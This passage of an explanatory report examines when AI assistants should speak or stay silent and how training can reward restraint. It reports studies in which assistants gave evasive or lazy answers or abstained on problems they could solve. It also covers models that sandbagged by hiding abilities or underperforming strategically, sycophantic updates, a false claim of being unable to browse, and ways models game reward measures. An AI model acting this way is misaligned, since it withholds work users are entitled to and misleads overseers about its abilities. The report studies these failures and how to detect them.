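Suppose the harm of a false alarm is 1. For smoke rising from a pan, M might be 100 and n 0.9, so the assistant should speak if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the user would welcome the warning. For a film recommendation, M might be 1 and n 0.5, so the assistant should speak only if the chance that the user would welcome it is more than 67 per cent.

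This rule compares speaking now with never speaking, so it leaves out the option of waiting. Say a group is planning a trip and the model has found some hotel prices. While the group is still choosing dates, the prices might be worth 2 points to them. Once the group is discussing hotels, they would be worth 5. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the discussion will get that far, waiting is worth 4 points, so the model should wait. A warning about smoke should come immediately, because delay makes it less useful.

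### Where examples of silence come from

Recorded conversations contain many examples of silence because people keep quiet most of the time. In a meeting of five, each remark has four listeners, and usually at most one of them speaks next, which leaves at least three examples of staying silent. Nama and colleagues describe Speak or Stay Silent, a dataset of meetings, episodes of *Friends* and company earnings calls with labels at each point where the speaker might change.

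Besides being lopsided, these examples don't show that help would have been unwelcome when a listener kept quiet, because the listener may have been shy or not known how to help. People also expect different things of an assistant than of a colleague. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that models trained only on conversations between people may learn general timing without learning what people expect in a particular situation.

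Nama and colleagues therefore had models write conversations that included an assistant. GPT-4 Turbo turned each of 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers into a discussion among two to six people. After every human message, the assistant either contributed or produced the no-reply symbol. It contributed in only about one example in seven, so a model that never spoke would be right 86 per cent of the time. The two smallest models the team trained learned never to speak, much like the models that learned always to abstain.

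For Llama 3.1 8B, they measured wrong interruptions as a share of the turns that called for silence, and missed help as a share of the turns that called for a contribution:

| Training | Wrong interruptions | Missed help |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 73% | 13% |
| Trained on the examples | 4% | 52% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 23% | 19% |

The last step, reinforcement learning, is a worse compromise than it looks because turns that call for silence are far more common than turns that call for speaking. In 100 turns with the same mix as the training data, it would add about five useful contributions and about 16 wrong interruptions. That is an improvement only if missing a chance to help is more than three times as bad as interrupting wrongly. The reward included an extra penalty for wrong interruptions, so the shift towards speaking presumably came from its bonuses for suitable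 or nearly well-timed contributions.

The test conversations came from the same process as the training data. The error rates therefore measure how closely a model matches GPT-4 Turbo on when an assistant should speak, and real groups may have different preferences.

### Group chats

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations, in groups of two to four, about research or about planning a trip or an event. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed. Group members then marked the best point in the conversation for each message and the range of points where it would have been acceptable, or said that it shouldn't appear at all.

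The researchers gave the messages to 15 models and tested some of them both with and without extra reasoning. In the realistic version of the test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide after each turn whether to post the message. In the easiest version, it saw the whole conversation first.

| | Someone's best point | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
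| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing everything | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Other people, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models deciding in real time when to post sent 46.4 per cent of their messages before anyone in the group would have found them acceptable, and only 1 per cent too late for everyone. Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons the models gave when posting. In 92.8 per cent of cases, the reason was that the message was relevant to the current turn, while only 0.14 per cent explicitly weighed waiting for a later turn.

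The task is also hard for people. Outsiders who had to decide live placed 39.7 per cent of messages too early. They did slightly better than the models, but with only 192 placements, the difference could be chance. Even members of the same group all chose the same best point for only 30 per cent of messages, although 77 per cent of messages had at least one point that everyone accepted. A reasonable target for a model is to choose one of those accepted points.

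This experiment provides little evidence about when a model should stay silent. The participants had written the messages to be helpful, and only 4 per cent of their judgements were against showing a message.

Other work suggests that models often follow a fixed habit instead of judging each case. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), models moderating simulated discussions intervened at nearly every opportunity, despite instructions to do so only when necessary. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared models with human moderators and found that some models intervened constantly while others hardly ever did. A single system can do both, as in *PTFA* (2025), where the system sent its first message eight minutes into one session, to "start" a discussion already full of ideas, and at other times replied to every comment.

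*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The researchers interviewed 17 users chosen for their varied opinions, so the interviews can't show how common any problem was. One user approved when the assistant asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. Another complained that it mistook a healthy debate for a conflict and proposed a meeting. A colleague explained that people then had to turn down a meeting neither side had wanted.

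Several users thought an assistant should prove itself by answering when asked before it starts speaking up unprompted. This would also give a team time to learn which kinds of interruption it wants. But the team would miss some help early on, such as a warning about an obscure bug that the assistant found in a way no human would have tried.

Letting users call the model by name avoids much of the difficulty of deciding when it should speak. When group chats launched in November 2025, OpenAI said in *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* that it had taught ChatGPT to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet, and that users could get a response by mentioning its name. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* describes ChatGPT as a cautious participant that wouldn't join an argument about dinner unless someone brought it in. OpenAI began withdrawing group chats on 9 July 2026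 to keep the product simple, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

### Voice conversation

Many voice assistants wait for a pause and then reply. But *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes that pauses within a person's turn are typically longer than the gaps between turns, so an assistant that relies on pauses will cut people off while they think.

Newer "full-duplex" models listen and speak at the same time. Some, such as Moshi and PersonaPlex, produce a text token every 80 milliseconds, using a special padding token when there are no words to say. They therefore choose between speech and silence about 12 times a second.

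Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested what makes such models speak. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and changed one sentence in each, so that the speaker asked the model a question, say, or made a false claim. They shortened the gaps between words so that the model had to react to the content. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model started to speak within four seconds:

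| What the speaker did | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made an ordinary remark | 7 | 10 | 0 | 42 |
| Asked the model a question | 15 | 34 | 1 | 35 |
| Made a false claim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| Mentioned an imminent dangerous action | 10 | 16 | 0 | 42 |
| Paused for 1.5 seconds | 12 | 83 | 98 | 68 |

Raon spoke almost continuously, while MiniCPM-o waited for a pause. None of the four models spoke up much more often for a false claim or a danger than for an ordinary remark. Moshi and PersonaPlex behaved the same even when the speaker began by asking them to interrupt if anything was wrong or unsafe.

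Peng and colleagues then left ten seconds of silence after the key sentence. Moshi and PersonaPlex questioned a false claim in only 14 to 15 per cent of their replies to one, and warned of danger in 4 to 7 per cent of their replies to a hazard. Since the silence gave them time to speak, finding a chance to do so isn't the main problem. Models like these would be little use for monitoring hazards such as a pan on the stove. However, the speech was synthetic, and the test didn't include the voice modes of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

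A voice model also has to judge when to keep talking. Listeners often say "mm-hm" without wanting a turn, and a system that treats this as an interruption will stop mid-sentence. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems and found that these false alarms were most common in casual conversation, where people make these sounds most.

Tests of when a model should stay silent have to allow some speech. *Duplex-MPE* (2026), a test with several speakers, marks periods when the assistant should be quiet but accepts brief acknowledgements such as "Got it." It penalized one model for saying "This math is wrong," although if the math was wrong, some speakers would have wanted to know.

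### Assistants that speak unprompted

When an assistant watches someone work, the best time to speak is often between tasks. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five working days. An assistant offered to improve their code when they gave it an unclear instruction, when they rejected one of its edits, and when they committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history).

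The programmers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers that followed a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction. After a rejected edit, they opened 31 per cent of 39 offers and dismissed 62 per cent. One programmer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed. The assistant offered a review after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more of the kind of help the programmer had just rejected. In a fairer comparison, the assistant would make the same offer at randomly chosen moments. The study also can't show how many chances to help the assistant missed, since the assistant could speak at only three kinds of moment.

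The programmers gave the assistant 72.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and 66 per cent said it helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27 per cent rated its suggestions as reliable. They took 45 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency, but the programmers may also have examined the unrequested suggestions less carefully.

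An AI maths tutor had more success by speaking rarely. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), the tutor watched 40 people write out their working and repeatedly checked it for errors. It waited after 96 per cent of these checks and sent eight people no messages. The other 32 received about four messages each and rated them as supportive rather than interrupting. The tutor may have been too quiet, since 12 people wanted more messages, including 11 who had already received some.

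The tutor spoke when it had evidence of a mistake, not because someone had paused. Such evidence is probably a better trigger than a pause, which may only mean that the person is thinking. People also seldom asked the tutor to find their errors, so they would have missed much of this help if it had waited for a request.

### Agents that work in the background

An agent that works alone for an hour could report every step, but the user would have to keep reading. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits the number of questions an agent may ask during a task and penalizes each one. A judge model scores how easy the question is to read and respond to, out of 20, and how valuable the answer is likely to be, out of 10. A question that scores 15 and 8 gets a penalty of 0.25 for the user's effort and 0.2 for being partly avoidable, or 0.45 in all.

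Users value their attention differently, so the same work also calculates how much a user must value attention for two agents to be equally good. Suppose one agent asks more questions, scores 0.09 points higher on the task, and takes up 0.45 more units of the user's attention. Anyone who values a unit of attention at more than 0.2 points should prefer the quieter agent.

Progress reports don't need to interrupt the user. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a task view that users can open at any time to check the task's state, change the goal or take control. The agent asks for attention only when it needs to, and its request leads to the same view. This works well for routine progress, but the agent still needs the user's approval before making an irreversible payment.

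### What does the silence mean?

People read meaning into one another's silences, but a user may not be able to tell whether a silent model has nothing to add, isn't listening or has crashed. A cook relying on an assistant to watch the stove could be in danger if they take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong when it has crashed or isn't listening.

One remedy is a short acknowledgement. In an experiment in *Wait for It* (2026), a robot seemed more alive to people when it filled a delay with a phrase such as "Let me see" than when it stayed silent. Such phrases suit a model that is preparing an answer, but not one that has decided not to speak, because they lead the user to expect an answer.

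Acknowledgements can also mislead a group. Users of the workplace assistant told Qadri et al. that coworkers use emoji reactions to show that they have seen a message or dealt with it. One user said that when the assistant reacted to a request for help, people assumed somebody was handling it and said nothing, so the person who had asked got no help. An assistant that can't help should either not react or make clear that the request is still open.

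A model that may be silent for a long time is safer with a visible status. The status could show whether the model is listening, muted or disconnected, without implying that the model has understood anything. It could also show how freely the model may speak. One user of the workplace assistant told it to respond less, and it agreed, but the user couldn't see whether or where it had stored the instruction. The model should always reply to a direct question, so that people can check that it still works.

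However, a status can't make a listening model harmless. Some of the teams moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the assistant couldn't read, because they considered it present even when it said nothing.

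## How can restraint be rewarded without teaching evasion or laziness?

Developers can reward restraint fairly safely if the reward depends on what the user ends up with, and if they check separately whether the model could have done more. A reward based on the reply alone is easy to game, because for every kind of restraint there is a lazy or evasive reply that reads almost the same. Models can game each of the known safeguards, so developers need to use several at once.

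### Cheap imitations

| Restraint | Cheap imitation |
|---|---|
| A short answer that meets the need | A short answer that omits the one side effect that matters |
| "I don't know" in place of a guess | "I don't know" when the model could have worked it out |
| A question that the answer depends on | A question that puts off the work |
| A hint that lets a pupil take the next step | A hint given because the model can't solve the problem |
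| Silence when there is nothing to add | Silence because the model missed the smoke |

Training can favour these imitations because they are hard to mark wrong. "I don't know" contains no false claim, a question doesn't commit the model to an answer, and a vague hint fits almost any problem.

A judge who sees only the reply often can't tell restraint from evasion or laziness. Suppose a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", and the model says it isn't sure and points to a tool. The same reply would be right for "gremlin", so to mark it down for "hello", the judge would have to know that the model can recall the first hash but not the second. If the model gives a hint instead of a solution, the judge would have to know whether it could have solved the problem. Omissions from a short answer are easier to catch, but only for a judge who knows the subject or has a full answer for comparison.

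Automatic checks of wording have the same weakness. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) finds refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I am unable" and "I do not have". This is a reasonable way to remove refusals from a dataset, but a reward based on it would treat a true "I do not have that information" and a false one alike.

### Evasive assistants and lazy ones

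Developers ran into the evasion problem early. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests, and note that an assistant that always said "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

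Bai and colleagues designed their new assistant to engage with every request and explain any refusal. They first had a model criticize and revise its own replies according to written principles, then trained it on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of replies, and they used those comparisons to set the reward. They report that the resulting assistant was harmless and explained its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them.

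Bai and colleagues also told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This is an easy and sensible fix, but it only works when the judge can recognize evasion. A crowdworker can see that a reply changes the subject, but nobody can tell from the reply alone that "I'm not sure" is false.

The laziness complaints came a year later, in November 2023. A user quoted in Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* asked for a table and got only the first three lines, and was also told that the model couldn't read a link. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, many of the complaints were about incomplete answers, especially code.

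OpenAI replied on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. In a follow-up post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduces, it added that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. In January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo meant to finish tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy".

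None of this established a cause. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, mentions a developer who thought the model wrote shorter answers when given a December date than a May one. Nagpaul also reports the opposite complaint, from users who asked for a short summary and got an essay. A more useful example is a user whose ChatGPT said it couldn't browse the web. The user typed "yes you can", and it could. Most people would have believed the false claim.

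### Newer evidence of work left undone

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be as thorough as possible, it wrote 988. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712, so both models could have written more in the first place. But the added instruction didn't always help. When asked for eight items, GPT-4o gave five, and the instruction made its reply slightly shorter. The test also used only three prompts and models that are now old.

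Rewards for abstaining can produce behavior closer to giving up. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. They used the three-valued reward with a wrong-answer penalty (λ) from 0 to 20. In one puzzle, the model trained with a penalty of 10 produced the same reasoning as the model trained without a penalty, but stopped one step short of the solution and abstained.

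They read 44 of these abstentions and found that 59 per cent cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Only 14 per cent described reasoning that had reached a dead end. Replies of more than 4,096 tokens lost points, so the model had a reason to stop when it was running long, even if its explanations sound like laziness.

Whether such a stop is a fault depends on the penalty. With λ at 10, the answering threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the heavily penalized model was especially cautious. On three of them, the unpenalized model was right at least 98 per cent of the time, so the penalized model should have answered, but it abstained on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. On the other two, the unpenalized model was right 86 to 88 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold, so abstaining was correct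 under the reward even if the solution looked nearly finished.

A model may also pick up false modesty from the way it learns to talk. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares versions of a model trained to react as if they were capable or incapable, and reports that they differ in how readily they answer "I don't know". One of its checks uses only questions that both versions had answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option. Developers who train a model to sound humble would benefit from running the same check.

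Deliberate underperformance on tests is called sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models hid selected abilities when told to, and other work in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to. Those models were being evaluated, which is very different from helping a user with a homework problem. Still, the work means that a developer can't take a model's failure as proof that it couldn't do the task.

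The clearest recent example of a brevity instruction doing harm in a product is from April 2026, when Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The instruction made the code worse even though it limited only what the agent wrote for the user and allowed exceptions.

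### Paired prompts

A developer can write requests in pairs, so that restraint is right in one and wrong in the other. If a user asks "Who played Annie?", the model should ask which production they mean, but it should simply give the name if the question is "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" A pupil who asks a tutoring application for the dimensions of a garden should get a hint, while someone ordering a fence should get the dimensions. A short answer about ibuprofen may be fine for a healthy adult, but if the user mentions a stomach ulcer, the reply has to include a warning.

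The model should earn credit only when it handles both halves correctly. If each half counted separately, a model that always asked or never asked would score 50 per cent. When both halves must be right, either model scores zero, and one that asks at random half the time scores 25 per cent.

The sample that Su and Cardie used is suitable training material. It contains 575 ambiguous questions and 2,460 rewrites of them, each with only one meaning. Training on all of them would give the model about four clear questions for every ambiguous one, which might teach it that asking for clarification is rarely useful. Choosing one rewrite for each ambiguous question avoids this imbalance.

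Pairs catch fixed habits, but a model can learn to rely on surface differences between the two versions. Rewrites tend to be longer and often contain a year, so a model could learn to ask for clarification whenever a question is short and has no date. Some pairs should therefore include a long, detailed request that still lacks the crucial fact. Pairs about knowledge also go out of date. Once a model can run code, for example, answering "I don't know" when asked for the MD5 of "gremlin" is lazy, because the model could compute it.

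### Checking whether the model can answer

The most direct way to test an "I don't know" is to make the model answer anyway. Che and colleagues did this with a model that had learned in training to abstain almost every time, and it got almost all the easy questions right.

Asking the same model again each time it abstains also works. When Mohamadi and colleagues did this with puzzles, the model's share of right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, so many of its first abstentions were evidently premature.

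Another check uses a twin, a copy of the model trained without any penalty for mistakes, which almost never abstains. The version trained with a penalty of 1 abstained at least half the time on 154 hard maths problems. The twin got 34 per cent of those right, compared with 88.5 per cent of all the problems, so the penalised version was mostly abstaining on the right ones. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 878 problems, and the twin got 75 per cent of those right. That average is below the 91 per cent threshold, but the 878 may still include hundreds of problems that the twin always solves. A developer would have to compare the two models problem by problem to find them.

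These checks don't help when the model is supposed to know the solution but withhold it. In that case, the developer can test the model by asking for the solution outright. If the model can't solve the problem, the developer has reason to doubt its hints.

A model that is forced to answer could get the question wrong on purpose. To catch this, *Below-Chance Blindness* tests language models with a method psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. A score of only 8 almost certainly means the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

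The test fails if the model hides its knowledge without avoiding the right answers. When small models were told to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options instead. A model that always picks the first option will get about 25 right, just like one that knows nothing. Shuffling the options would show that it is ignoring their content, but not whether it knows the answers.

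### Rewarding the outcome

If the reward depends on how the conversation ends, a question that only postpones the work earns nothing. Several methods for training models to ask questions already score the questions by what happens after a simulated user replies. Training can address laziness the same way, by scoring the finished work. A program can check that a list of 23 weeks has 23 lines, or run the tests on a piece of code.

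A model will learn to do whatever its training measure rewards. Ma and Liu scored replies partly by whether they contained expected terms such as "superposition". That is fine for a one-off test, but a model trained on this score could mention every term without explaining any. Similarly, if a score only checks the number of items, a model asked for eight could satisfy it with four words for each.

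A model can also get a good outcome by making the user do the work. If a user requests an essay and the model asks what the essay should argue, then what the first paragraph should say, then how it should end, the final essay may be excellent but largely the user's work. To catch this, the developer can lower the essay's score for every word the user has to type, then compare the result with the score of the essay the model would have written straight away.

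Developers never learn about some outcomes. A user who missed a drug interaction because a short answer left it out is unlikely to tell them.

### Putting a price on questions and words

Charging for questions and words discourages needless ones, but the right prices are hard to choose. Here is a small example. The model's score is

value of the outcome − c × questions − w × words.

A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. Each question the model asks subtracts 0.1 (c), and each word it writes subtracts 0.001 (w). Full answers have 200 words, while questions, hints, short answers and "I don't know" have 20. The model's best guess about which Giants the user means is right 40 per cent of the time, and it has no chance of guessing correctly when the bakery opened. For the pupil with the garden problem, a hint scores 1 and the full solution only 0.2, because the pupil has an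 exam coming.

The first policy always answers in full. The second always asks a question first and then gives the right response. The third correctly chooses each time among a short answer, a question followed by the roster, "I don't know", and a hint.

| Request | Always answer fully | Always ask first | Choose by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| The Giants' roster | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
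| When the bakery opened | −1.20 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| The garden problem | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Average | −0.20 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

For the roster, guessing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the penalty for 200 words lowers that to −0.4. Asking first loses 0.1 for the question and 0.22 for the words, which leaves 0.68.

A model that always asks a question can't outscore one that chooses perfectly when to ask, unless questions earn a bonus. A reward for interactivity, like the one in CollabLLM, could act as such a bonus. If each question added 0.1 to the score instead of subtracting 0.1, always asking would average 0.77 and choosing case by case would average 0.71.

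Real models don't choose perfectly, though. Suppose the third policy fails to notice some of the ambiguous requests and answers them in full. Always asking then works as a kind of insurance. Whether it wins depends on the price of a question:

| Price of a question | Always asking wins if the other model misses more than |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% of ambiguous requests |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
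| 0.3 | It never wins |

The models that Su and Cardie tested asked for clarification on at most 5 per cent of ambiguous questions, so if the penalty for asking were 0.1 or 0.2, a model that always asked would outscore them. A harsher penalty for wrong answers also favours always asking. If the penalty is 3 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for asking, a model that always asks scores higher once the other model misses about 16 per cent.

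The mix of requests matters just as much. In the example, one request in four is ambiguous. If it were one in ten, with a penalty of 0.1 per question, a model that always asked could at best tie with one that never asked but got every clear request right. A developer who trains mainly on vague requests may produce a model that asks constantly, and not notice the problem until people start using it.

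Another danger is that the model learns to stall. In this example, a model that asked one question and then did nothing more would average −0.12, which is poor but better than the −0.20 for always answering in full. A model that starts out answering everything could therefore raise its score by stalling, much as models under a heavy penalty learn to abstain from everything.

Penalties also push models toward whatever isn't penalized. Penalizing each question encourages a model to ask one long question with five parts, and penalizing each word encourages it to drop its hedges. Basing the penalty on how many words the user has to read and type deals with the first problem. The second needs a separate check on whether the model still warns users when it is unsure.

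### Telling the user what was left out

A model that leaves something out can say so. OpenAI wants its models to say explicitly when they can't follow an instruction, then carry out the rest. If the model writes "these are the first 10 of 23 weeks", the user knows what is missing and can ask for it. A judge can also check that claim against the request, which is much easier than detecting an unstated omission.

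Requiring a model to state what it left out catches omissions the model knows about, but not a side effect it never thought of. The requirement is also easy to satisfy with boilerplate, since "there may be other considerations" is true of nearly every answer. The statement should therefore name the missing part. Admitting an omission should reduce the penalty for it but earn no points by itself, because otherwise a model could do half the work, admit to it and be rewarded for candour.

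### Approval and benefit

The answer people approve of at the time may not be the one that helps them later. In the garden problem, if the pupil's immediate approval is 1 for the solution and 0.3 for the hint, the solution scores 0.80 and the hint 0.28 after the length penalty. Scored by later benefit instead, the solution gets 0.00 and the hint 0.98. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the hint scores higher only when benefit makes up more than about 35 per cent of the weight.

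Developers can easily collect data on whether users approve of a reply, but not on whether it benefits them, so benefit can end up with almost no weight in training without anyone having decided that. In August 2024, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, though it said it couldn't yet explain exactly how the replies differed. In April 2025, it withdrew another update four days after announcing it, because the update was overly agreeable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that training for warmth, which users may well like, also makes models more sycophantic.

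Asking users later is a partial remedy, because a pupil who liked the solution on Monday may feel differently after Friday's exam. But the developer can't ask people who gave up on the hints and left, and those who remain can be wrong about what they learned, as the students in the Turkish trial were. Asking what happened ("Could you do the next one alone?") is better than asking whether the help felt useful. Even then, the developer has to work out which of a week's replies produced the outcome, and a model could still improve its results by encouraging people to report success.

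Complaints are also valuable because they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. Users reported that Claude Code was getting worse, but Anthropic's own tests and internal use didn't at first reproduce the problems. Three separate changes had affected different users at different times, and Anthropic found it hard to tell the early reports from normal variation. It began investigating in early March and fixed the last problem on 20 April.

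One of those changes shows that users' behaviour can be a misleading sign of approval. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. A developer looking only at which setting people used would have concluded that they were satisfied. When users said they would prefer a more intelligent default, Anthropic reversed the change.

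### Who should set the prices?

Somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize a mistake, a question to the user, and a minute of the user's reading time. It makes sense for the company to set a default penalty for mistakes that developers, and then users, can adjust. The same arrangement suits the other two penalties.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. This is reasonable for a recipe app, but less reasonable when a school chooses a pupil's tutor or a company requires an employee to use its assistant, since neither the pupil nor the employee can easily switch.

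The company also has a financial interest in short answers, because every word takes computing time. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to pursue revenue for its own sake, and notes that even generating text can take up users' time and money. But that rule applies to the model, not to the people who choose the penalty per word in training. Publishing the penalties, or at least what they are meant to reflect, would let outsiders judge whose time and money they account for.

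Letting users set the penalty for a wrong answer is appealing but doesn't yet work well. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, yet the models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained one model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, so a user who said that mistakes didn't matter would have got nearly the same assistant as one who said that they were disastrous. It behaved much like a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five.

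The training method can also change the penalty for mistakes that the developer set, as Che and colleagues showed for GRPO, so it is worth measuring the penalty that the finished model acts on. If a model starts answering once it has a 60 per cent chance of being right, it is treating a mistake as 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 times, as bad as a right answer is good. If the developer of a hospital application had set that ratio at 19, the model isn't ready to be used there.
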